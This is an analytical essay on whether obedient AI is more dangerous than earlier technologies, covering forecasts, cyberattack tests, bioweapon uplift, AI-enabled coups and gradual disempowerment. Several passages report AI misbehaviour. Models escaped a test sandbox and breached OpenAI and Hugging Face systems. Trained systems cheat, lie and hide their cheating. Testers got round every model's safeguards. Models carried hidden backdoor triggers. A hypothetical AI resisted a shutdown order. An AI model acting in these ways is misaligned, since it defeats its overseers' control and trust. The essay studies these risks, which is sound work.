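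Suppose a safe system passes a test 99% of the time, and a dangerous one recognises the test and passes 80% of the time. If a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test, passing lowers that chance to about 8%, while failing raises it to about 69%. Builders who bear the burden of proof would need many passes, or a test the system can't recognise.

### Ten weak arguments

Dai's answer to the demand for strong support was that no single argument had to be strong. If each of n independent arguments has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one is right is

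1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten arguments at 5% each give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

Now suppose that all ten depend on one premise that is 10% likely, and that each has an even chance of being right if the premise is true. Each argument still has a 5% chance, so a critic who examined them one at a time would see no difference. But the chance that at least one is right is now

0.1 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰)

or just under 10%. However many arguments of this kind someone adds, the total can't exceed the probability of the shared premise.

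Refuting one of the ten independent arguments lowers the total only from 40% to 37%, but refuting one of the linked arguments lowers it from 10% to about 5%, because its failure is evidence against the shared premise. Proving that premise would raise the total above 99%, so someone with ten linked arguments should work on the premise rather than look for an eleventh argument.

Dai's arguments share some premises. Most assume that AI will become extremely capable, which doesn't weaken the conditional claim, because that claim is about what happens once such AI exists. A greater weakness is the shared premise that people will respond badly when problems appear. If governments and companies respond well, many of the dangers Dai describes disappear together.

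Dai and Ngo disagreed about this premise in May 2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic. Dai thought the many needless deaths should make people pessimistic about how society would handle AI. Ngo had become slightly more optimistic because several countries were coping well, democracies had imposed lockdowns when he had not been sure they could, and the food shortages he had expected never came. One pandemic can't settle how people would respond to AI, but evidence about such responses affects many of Dai's arguments.

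Ngo also suspected a halo effect, in which a few carefully explored arguments about AI make people judge the rest too generously. He had therefore asked whether Dai's arguments would still convince someone who rejected the famous ones.

A weak argument sometimes deserves the credibility it gains from a famous one. If careful work on the famous argument raises a shared premise from 10% to 40%, every weak argument that depends on the premise rises from 5% to 20%, even if nobody has examined it. But support for one argument doesn't strengthen another that shares only its conclusion. Good evidence that AI will seek power for itself does not make it more likely that obedient AI will let one country's economy absorb the others. Many of Dai's arguments assume intent-aligned AI, so the well-explored case about misalignment gives them very little support.

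The formula for independent arguments is also easy to abuse. Someone who splits one 5% argument into five versions and counts them as independent gets 23%, even though the split adds no support. The probability given to each argument matters just as much, since ten independent arguments at 1% each give less than 10%. Dai's claim that the arguments are disjunctive is a good reason not to dismiss the danger after refuting a few of them, but it gives little reason to think the danger is likely until someone has checked what the arguments share and how plausible each one is alone.

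### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It put them in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got out and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reported that nobody had intended this and that the models were trying to solve the test. Agents had been messaging one another in unexpected ways since May, and in early July they had caused an outage. OpenAI also said that the safeguards on its products would have detected the break-in.

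This was much closer to the missing evidence than anything Hadshar found in 2023. The models gained access their operators did not want them to have and harmed an outside company in the process. But they did it to solve a test, and OpenAI did not report that they were trying to gain lasting power.

Christiano made the breach part of his case in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He argued that training rewards AI systems for high scores, so they come to want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the systems sometimes learn to hide it better. He thought the breach had followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control.

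Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems running the world as humans do today, with Donald Trump as helpless to stop them as an ordinary person would be against the US military. He saw a high risk of this within three years. Constantin (2026) reported Christiano's shorter-term estimate, about 10%, in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reported that he also sees a one in three chance that, unless development slows, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If the two estimates refer to the same course of events, Christiano thinks such a system would have roughly a 30% chance of taking over in that time.

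He based the short timetable partly on mathematics, where he believed the advances AI brought in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He asked what would happen if AI research sped up in the same way. He also thought no current method had more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

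This is serious evidence for the fear of misaligned AI. In the invented figures from the start of the dispute, the risk of catastrophe was 20% if AI was misaligned, 1% if it was intent-aligned and 10.5% overall. Suppose someone concludes from the breach that misalignment is 80% likely instead of 50%. The overall risk rises to 16.2%, which strengthens the plain unique-danger claim. But the conditional claim gains no support, because the breach was not an example of AI doing what its operators wanted, so the risk from intent-aligned AI stays at 1%.

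Part of the evidence does carry over. A model that can break into a company without anyone wanting it to could presumably also do so on request. Christiano described how AI might use hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons against humanity, and an obedient system would give its owner the same abilities. The breach therefore supports the premise that AI will be powerful. It doesn't show what owners would do with that power, or whether the result would be worse than nuclear weapons. Anyone who cites it for the conditional claim needs other evidence on both points.

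### What forecasters expect

The best-known attempt to get agreement on such risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants, experts in fields related to threats to humanity and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Of the 169 forecasters, 80 were superforecasters. Over four stages, they explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with prizes for doing well.

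In the forecasting tournament described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, their estimates were about 12% and 2%. According to the same article, the organisers hoped that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus, but in most categories it did not.

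The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from May and June 2026, in which the Institute asked about the same size of catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

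The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. Getting an overall estimate also requires judging how fast AI will improve. Someone who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, and ignored anything in between, would average 2% and 10% to get 6% for 2100.

The survey is somewhat relevant to whether AI is uniquely dangerous, because the Institute also asked about catastrophes from every cause, including nuclear war and natural pandemics. The median expert expects AI to account for about two thirds of the total risk this century if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. But some experts who gave AI a large share did so because they expected it to play a part in almost any disaster. They might count a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning as an AI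 catastrophe, so the result does not show that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

The Institute did not divide the catastrophe figures between misaligned AI and misuse. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing so in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. They estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, both with no new precautions and with cost-effective ones.

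| Source of catastrophe | No new precautions | Cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI concentrating power in a few hands | 18% | 11% |

The experts considered misuse and the concentration of power at least as likely to cause a catastrophe as misalignment. This is probably the best survey evidence that solving misalignment would leave much of the danger in place. But the differences between the rows are too small to mean much, since the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15% to 27%. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, and the categories overlap. For example, a separate category for "dangerous capabilities", at 21.5%, combined misuse, misalignment and accidents.

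A more serious difficulty is that either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so causing losses on that scale doesn't make something uniquely dangerous. The low threshold also helps explain why these figures are so much higher than the panel's 0.08% to 1% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues add that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

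None of these surveys included a question about the conditional claim. Respondents would need to assume that AI does what its operators want, estimate the chance that it causes a global catastrophe, and then make the same estimate for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. The question would also have to specify the operators, since people may expect much less harm from careful companies than from anyone who can download a model.

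In a 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part because the organisers had not specified how extinction would happen. His complaint matters here because an account of how extinction would happen has to include whether the AI obeyed its operators.

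Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute had to correct its report on an earlier survey. The survey asked people to predict how the panel would later judge AI's progress, but the report presented their answers as the chances of each outcome. Someone who expects 30% of a panel to say that it rained does not necessarily think there was a 30% chance of rain.

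Even perfect agreement among forecasters would be weaker evidence than the number of people suggests. If a hundred experts have all read the same three arguments, their opinions aren't independent, just as Dai's ten arguments wouldn't be if they shared a premise. A record of accurate predictions about elections or next year's prices is little evidence of skill at predicting the end of civilisation. Forecasts are most useful here for showing how much informed people disagree, which keeps either side from claiming that every expert agrees with it.

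### Dangers that are hard to explain

A danger can fail these tests and still be large. Suppose researchers have studied one threat well enough to put its risk of catastrophe at 1%. They understand a second threat poorly, and give it a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of carrying a 30% risk of catastrophe. The second threat's overall risk is 3%, so it deserves more concern, even though it is probably harmless. Garfinkel worries more about AI for this reason. He added that if the risk were small, it would be hard for anyone to become confident of that.

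Garfinkel also showed how to make a common but vague worry easier to assess: that AI might cause humanity to lose control of its future. He objected that no generation has ever had such control, since nobody decided that farming would replace hunting or that slavery would become common. He suggested three clearer versions of the fear: even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, people might be unusually unhappy with the world they live in, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and choose its future.

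Garfinkel pointed out that his clearer versions of the fear could all come true even if AI systems did roughly what their users wanted. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. It failed for political reasons that better engineering would not have fixed. Garfinkel's versions are therefore relevant to the conditional claim, though he did not argue that they were likely.

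Dai went further in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He called a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure or falls into a common blind spot. He reasoned that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while they can see an unsolved problem, but may well release one with a problem they don't understand. Solving legible problems could therefore do harm by bringing forward the release of a system that still has illegible ones.

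The argument depends on leaders waiting when they see a problem. OpenAI's pause in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach, fits that assumption. But a company that fears losing to a competitor may release a system despite problems that everyone understands, and in that case work on the obvious problems is still valuable.

If Dai is right about leaders, the dangers that remain will mostly be obscure ones. Suppose there are ten real dangers, five obvious and five obscure, and leaders deal with four of the obvious ones but only one of the obscure ones. Then four of the five that remain are obscure. But if people have also thought of 200 obscure dangers that are not real, only 4 of the 204 remaining obscure worries are real, or about 2%. Dai's reasoning is a good guide to where unsolved problems are likely to be, but it does not make any particular obscure worry likely to be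 real.

A commenter under *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* complained that it gave no concrete examples, much as Ngo had complained about Dai's abstractions five years earlier. Another commenter was most worried about the filters society uses to decide what counts as a "real problem". That fear is reasonable, because officials who act only on what they already understand will miss some problems. But someone with a bad argument can also tell critics who find it confused that the problem is illegible to them. If that reply is accepted, no criticism can count against the argument.

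One way to limit the excuse that a danger is hard to explain is to treat continued obscurity as weak evidence against it. Suppose that after several years of work, supporters of such claims can clearly explain 60% of real dangers and 20% of imaginary ones. Then 40% of real dangers and 80% of imaginary ones are still obscure, so continued obscurity halves the odds that a danger is real. A danger that was first given a 10% chance of being real would fall to about 5%. If nobody has yet tried to explain a danger, its probability should not be lowered for this reason.

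*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists problems that Dai had spent years trying to explain. Some are much harder to explain than others. The need for AI to be good at philosophy is still difficult to state in a way that a sceptic could test. It is easier to grasp that AI could concentrate wealth and power, or make attack easier than defence. Neither of these problems requires AI to disobey anyone, and people can look for evidence about both in economics and military history.

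## Obedient AI in the hands of people who misuse it

AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of advanced AI, lists ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence. Two of them require only obedient AI and people who misuse it. The "human non-alignment" argument is that people who agree on what is good today might choose very different futures if they had far more power, and that AI may give some of them that power, with results that could be catastrophic by everyone else's values. The "catastrophic tools" argument is that AI will speed up the development of other technologies that could endanger humanity, and will let more people use them.

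AI Impacts also lists objections, including that the human non-alignment argument applies to anything that empowers people and so fails to show that AI is unusually dangerous. Steam power also let some people impose a future that others hated, as colonial empires did with steamships and railways, so the argument as it stands shows only that people can abuse power.

Anyone defending the conditional claim has to add something true of AI but not of steam. They could argue that AI will let many more people cause mass destruction, or that it will let a few people rule without anyone else's cooperation. Keeping powerful AI away from the public protects against the first danger but worsens the second. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe.

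### A break-in for $168

Computer attacks provide the best evidence that AI can widen access to destructive ability. The Hugging Face breach was weak evidence about obedient AI because nobody had asked the models to break into that company. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since asked models to attack a simulated network it built, called Zero Energy, for a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI gave the models one objective, to take administrative control of the research systems, and didn't tell them how to do it.

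In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had not deliberately left a way in. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April, the best result had been a model's first success against a small, weakly defended network.

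Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had switched off one of Windows' defences for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A faulty router setting also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they did not need to break in from outside, although they still had no passwords.

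AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reported. The models could indeed do better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human partner. But a floor should exclude help that an attacker wouldn't get, such as the router fault. All 23 successes were also against the same network, so they show that the models are consistent, but not how many other networks they could enter.

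Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a clearer limit. It concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evasion, up from 51%. So it improved most at finding and exploiting flaws, which Zero Energy tested, and barely improved at evasion, which Zero Energy largely left out.

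Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Unlike real companies, Zero Energy had no old machines that had gone years without updates.

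This is strong evidence that an obedient AI can do skilled, harmful work at a price almost anyone could pay. A manual or a search engine can also spread knowledge, but the reader still has to do the work, whereas these models did it themselves when given a single objective. That difference still holds despite the objection about steam power.

The evidence falls short of the conditional claim, however. The models obtained an administrator's credentials and stopped there. In the year to August 2026, Britain's NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and judged 80 to be nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The NCSC found that AI made attacks easier, faster and cheaper, but its chief executive blamed the underlying weakness on years of neglected basic security. Eighty serious incidents in a year are a heavy burden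 for one country, but they are far less harmful than a nuclear war. A computer attack that harmful would have to disable services such as power and water across many countries for long enough to kill enormous numbers of people, and Zero Energy did not test whether AI could do that.

### Defenders have the same tools

Defenders can use AI to find the same weaknesses first. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams built AI systems to search software in which the organisers had hidden 70 flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reported in August 2025 that the systems found 54 (77%) and repaired 43, at about $152 per fix. A year earlier, they had found 37% of the flaws. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to look for errors in its own cloud system and found several, including one that would have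 let an attacker impersonate other users.

A defender has to fix every flaw an attacker could find, because one is enough for a break-in. The number of findable flaws left unfixed therefore matters more than the similar costs of a repair ($152) and a break-in ($168). An attacker using the same systems as DARPA's contestants would have found the same 54 flaws, 11 of which would still have been open. An attacker with a better system might have found some of the 16 that the contestants missed.

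Defenders can also start earlier, because a software company can search its product for weaknesses before selling it, whereas an attacker usually has to wait for the release. But they lose this advantage if customers take months to install the repair. Haigh advised organisations to deal with weaknesses in exposed systems within hours, and admitted that little of his advice was new. Many organisations have ignored it for years, which is a reason to doubt that defence will keep pace even where it could.

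None of this applies easily to biology, because nobody can distribute a vaccine overnight the way a company can send a software fix to a million computers.

### How many people could start an epidemic

Swoboda and colleagues describe two ways AI could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. It could help experts devise more dangerous agents, and it could give expert knowledge to people who lack it. They note that fears of this misuse and fears of runaway AI rest on different assumptions about what AI can do, and that the latter typically presuppose AGI. AI could help someone make these weapons without being able to outwit humanity.

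A lack of skill seems to hold back some people who want to commit mass murder. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo but harmed nobody. Two years later it killed 13 people there with nerve gas, far fewer than it might have.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of AISI tests. AI systems outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge. They also helped people without training succeed at laboratory work they previously could not have done. The second finding matters more, because laboratory work takes practical skill that textbooks don't easily teach. But producing a weapon takes much more than succeeding at a laboratory task, and the summary does not report how much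 closer anyone came to producing one. The same help would be useful to someone making a vaccine.

The danger depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe and how likely each is to do it. If they act independently, the earlier formula for independent arguments also gives the chance that at least one of them does.

In an invented example, 1,000 able experts each have a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, so the total risk is about 0.1% a year. If AI raised the number of able people to 100,000 and the newcomers were as dangerous as the experts, the risk would be about 9.5%. But newcomers might fail much more often, or have more trouble getting materials. If each was one hundredth as dangerous as an expert, the total risk would be about 0.2%.

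In that last case, AI has doubled the risk, so it accounts for half of the total. Doubling is a useful benchmark for the uniqueness test. If we blame AI only for the danger it adds, it must more than double the danger from engineered pathogens to count as more dangerous than they already were. Laboratory evidence makes some increase plausible, but doesn't establish whether it is 10% or tenfold.

AI Impacts raises two further objections to the catastrophic tools argument: developing a terrible technology does not make anyone likely to use it, and technologies capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon even with fairly advanced AI. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme supports the first objection, since it ran for decades without causing a global catastrophe. But a government that starts an epidemic risks losing its own country, and a cult that wants the world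 to end has no such reason to hold back. The first objection is therefore weakest for the small groups that AI would help most.

The defender of the conditional claim can also add risks together. One AI system might help people carry out cyberattacks, design pathogens and build nuclear weapons, while a pathogen or a warhead can't help with the others. If AI added one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe through each of five technologies, it would add close to five points in total, which might be more than any one of them had posed before. This seems to me a better argument for uniqueness than any single kind of misuse, though nobody has reliable figures for these risks.

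### Soldiers who refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The plotters had weapons but needed people to use them. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and all of these people can refuse, strike, leak plans or change sides. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems and robots could do these jobs and obeyed one person, that person could seize power against the wishes of almost everyone else. Davidson and his co-authors thought that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies were the most likely to try, and that such a takeover could happen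 even in an established democracy.

Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each has a 70% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 3%. If machines that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 49%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a coup may succeed with a few battalions if the rest stay in their barracks. Even so, it is clear enough that obedient machines would make a coup easier.

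A plotter might also arrange the loyalty in secret. The head of an AI company could tell its systems to train successors that serve the head while appearing to serve everyone. Those successors could pass the loyalty on until systems that shared it were running an army. Researchers have already trained models that behave normally until a trigger sets off hidden behaviour. This shows that hidden instructions are possible, though an allegiance that survives several generations of systems and military testing would be much harder to achieve.

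*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power. It adds that if machines do most of the work, most income will go to the owners of capital and land, and other people will find it hard to regain influence through hard work. It also notes that a cyberattack on an automated army might let the attacker take control of it, not just disable it. A plotter would then not need to command the army beforehand, so the Zero Energy result is relevant here too.

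*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and may be cheaper. It asks whether military AI can allow the kind of human disobedience that helped avert nuclear war. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The paper suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons.

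Disobedience is not always a safeguard, since most military coups begin with officers disobeying their own government. An army of machines that obeyed only the lawful authorities would make a coup by colonels nearly impossible, but it would be most dangerous if its lawful commander wanted to use it to stay in power. Automation may therefore replace one kind of coup with another, and the balance between the two risks depends on who can give the machines orders and who can stop them.

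### What would have to go wrong next

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must explain how concentrated power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail, even when the AI does what its operators intend. Davidson and his co-authors have a good explanation for why strikes, mutinies and mass resignations would fail: the ruler would no longer need the people who take part in them. But courts, elections, foreign governments and rival AI companies could still act. The argument for catastrophe is therefore most convincing if one project has far better AI than all the others, or if the armed forces are already automated before anyone has limited who may command them.

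*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that AI could also strengthen institutions by improving record keeping and coordination and reducing corruption. The paper argues that this will depend on whether AI mainly helps the people who provide oversight or replaces them. An auditor with an AI assistant may catch a minister diverting money to a private militia, but nobody will if the minister has replaced the auditor with an AI that obeys the minister.

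The argument about coups passes the substitution test better than the others. Radio, tanks and secret police files all made rulers stronger, but they needed people to operate them, and some tank crews have turned against their rulers. If AI became capable enough, it could give a ruler an entire army and civil service that could not object, which no earlier technology has done.

But a new danger is not necessarily a greater one. Twentieth-century dictators killed tens of millions of people without AI, and a global nuclear war could kill far more. To be worse than that, an AI-enabled dictatorship would probably have to spread across the world or last for a very long time. Both are possible, because a government with a commanding lead in AI might conquer its rivals, and one that needs nobody's cooperation would be hard to overthrow. But these further steps are supported only by reasoning, and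 the need for them makes the whole sequence less probable.

The result depends heavily on the figures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody gains exclusive control of sufficiently powerful obedient AI, a 25% chance that this person then tries to seize power, a 40% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 25% chance that the outcome is a global catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then 0.5%, well below the 5% assumed for the worst earlier technology in the first example about the conditional claim. If each step has a 50% chance instead, the total is 6.25% and the conditional claim is true. Both sets of figures are guesses, and I know of no evidence that would rule out either.

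### Obedient to whom

Breakthrough Journal calls the concept of misalignment incoherent because people call a model misaligned both when it follows instructions to make a bioweapon and when it breaks instructions by hacking a website. The contradiction disappears once someone specifies whose wishes the model should follow.

The companies do not sell fully obedient AI. GPT-6 Astra, for example, obeys OpenAI before it obeys the user. OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also trained it to refuse a wider range of requests that could serve either good or bad ends when they come from users the company considers high-risk.

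Refusals reduce the danger from ordinary users, but with an 8.5% failure rate, someone who made eight independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts would resemble one another, and the company might notice them and close the account. AISI's testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested, although finding a general one took minutes for one model and several hours for a later model.

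Open-weight models lack even this protection, because anyone can download one and train it to stop refusing, with no company monitoring how it is used. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach the abilities seen in the Zero Energy test during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If he is right, refusals by commercial models will mostly give defenders more time.

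A model's ordinary refusals offer no protection against a coup by its developer, because the developer decides what the model refuses. An effective safeguard would have to bind the developer as well.

| Whom the system obeys | Whom it refuses | Who could still misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever is using it | Nobody | Anyone with access |
| Its developer, and users within the developer's limits | Users who ask for forbidden help | The developer, and anyone who gets round the limits |
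| Its developer, but only within the law | The developer too, if an order is unlawful | Anyone who can change the law or retrain the system |

The conditional claim is easiest to defend for the first row and hardest for the third. Its defenders can't estimate the danger from a system that will do anything for anyone and then apply that estimate to a system that refuses some requests. Its critics can't cite refusals as evidence that obedience is safe, because a system that refuses is protecting people by disobeying someone.

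A system that refuses unlawful orders, as in the third row, has to judge which orders are unlawful, and it may be wrong. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous fault and orders the system to shut down, and the system mistakes this for part of a coup. If it resists, it has become the kind of AI that people worried about misalignment fear. Human soldiers can make the same mistake, but they will not all make it at once, as thousands of copies of one model might.

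## Harm from obedient AI when nobody means harm

The strictest form of the conditional claim is that AI would be more dangerous than any earlier technology even if all developers and operators meant well and every AI system tried to do what its operator wanted. OpenAI has asserted something close to this without arguing for it. Others have given arguments, mostly about what happens when millions of people each make a sensible decision to rely on AI.

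### Institutions that can do without people

In January 2025 six researchers, among them Jan Kulveit and David Duvenaud, described a danger they called gradual disempowerment. They reasoned that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People control institutions openly by voting and choosing what to buy, and less visibly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does all this work more cheaply, institutions can carry on without most people and have less reason to treat them well.

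Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on wages. A long general strike would ruin the government. Thirty years later, AI companies pay it $195 billion a year and taxes on wages bring in $5 billion. People may live comfortably on payments from the state, but a general strike would now cost the government 2.5% of its revenue and stop almost no work.

Kulveit and his co-authors applied similar reasoning to culture. A belief that stopped its followers from working or feeding themselves used to die out with them. If AI does the work and also produces most of what people read and watch, such beliefs can spread further before anything stops them. Losses in one area can cause losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that favour automation, and AI-written media can make those laws popular.

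This can happen without any AI system disobeying. A delivery company's AI replaces drivers because the company wants lower costs, and a finance ministry's AI recommends tax breaks for data centres because the ministry wants growth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that each decision to delegate can be reasonable even though together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. It calls the result permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, though they might still be numerous and prosperous. Kulveit and his co-authors thought the process could even end in extinction, because people need a lot of land and energy that a machine economy could put to other uses.

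Oil-producing countries offer some evidence about governments. Those that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' work, and many are undemocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive oil money. Pensioners are another counterexample, since they have great political influence in many democracies although most no longer work. Neither case fully tests the theory, because Norway still needs its workers, and pensioners live among people whose work the state needs.

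### Who would own the machines

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes that Tom Davidson, a co-author of the 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, wrote after a couple of days on the argument, concludes that its convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. Wages would disappear, he argued, but people would still own companies and other capital, and faithful AI systems would invest their money well. If AI systems somehow earned income of their own, governments could tax it at more than half. He thought people with most of the money would also keep control of culture, because AI would have to produce what they wanted to buy.

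Kulveit replied that property is only as safe as the state that protects it. A worker who loses their savings can keep earning, but someone who lives entirely on investments may have nothing left. Another reply pointed out that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic, with or without an AI adviser. Davidson answered that this would concentrate wealth among people who could invest, not transfer it to AI.

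Kulveit also thought Davidson had misunderstood how culture works. Economists usually take people's preferences as given, but culture largely forms them, so whoever produces most of the culture can change what people want to buy. He gave the example of anonymous social media accounts that influence political debate in the United States and are run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money.

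Davidson's strongest objection was to ask why a few dozen leaders of governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control when truthful AI advisers could warn them it was happening. Kulveit answered that the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they direct it. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in what it collects. If a government's AI is loyal to the state as a whole, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes, while an AI loyal to the president personally moves the country toward dictatorship.

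A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and its allies drove out James II, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew this. The history supports Kulveit's point that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is a poor model for a process that nobody intends and few people notice.

Kulveit's dilemma also shows a gap in the conditional claim. Christiano defined an aligned system by what its operator wants, but a ministry doesn't want things as a person does. It has laws, budgets and targets, and a system that faithfully pursues the targets may do things that no one who works there would choose. Some people would call that system obedient and others misaligned. Kulveit used "aligned" to mean roughly that AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well, and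 he thought disempowerment could happen anyway. Davidson thought that AI that met this standard would make disempowerment much less likely.

Davidson guessed that the disempowerment of everyone, with technical alignment solved, was about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power. If such a catastrophe had a 20% chance, the disempowerment of everyone would have a 2% chance, less than the 5% assumed for the worst earlier technology in the first example of the conditional claim. But disempowerment could be catastrophic without including everyone. Davidson accepted that markets and politics might leave nearly everyone without influence while a few owners kept theirs, even if nobody seized power. In the strict form of the claim, those owners mean well, so they would presumably look after everyone else. Their grandchildren might not, and by then people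 could no longer put pressure on them through strikes or tax revolts.

### A million and a half conversations

Much of this argument depends on whether people notice when AI is bad for them. Davidson expected the market to help, because others would see people who let AI exploit their weaknesses doing badly, and would copy those who were doing well. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

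A conversation counted as potentially disempowering if it could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of harm.

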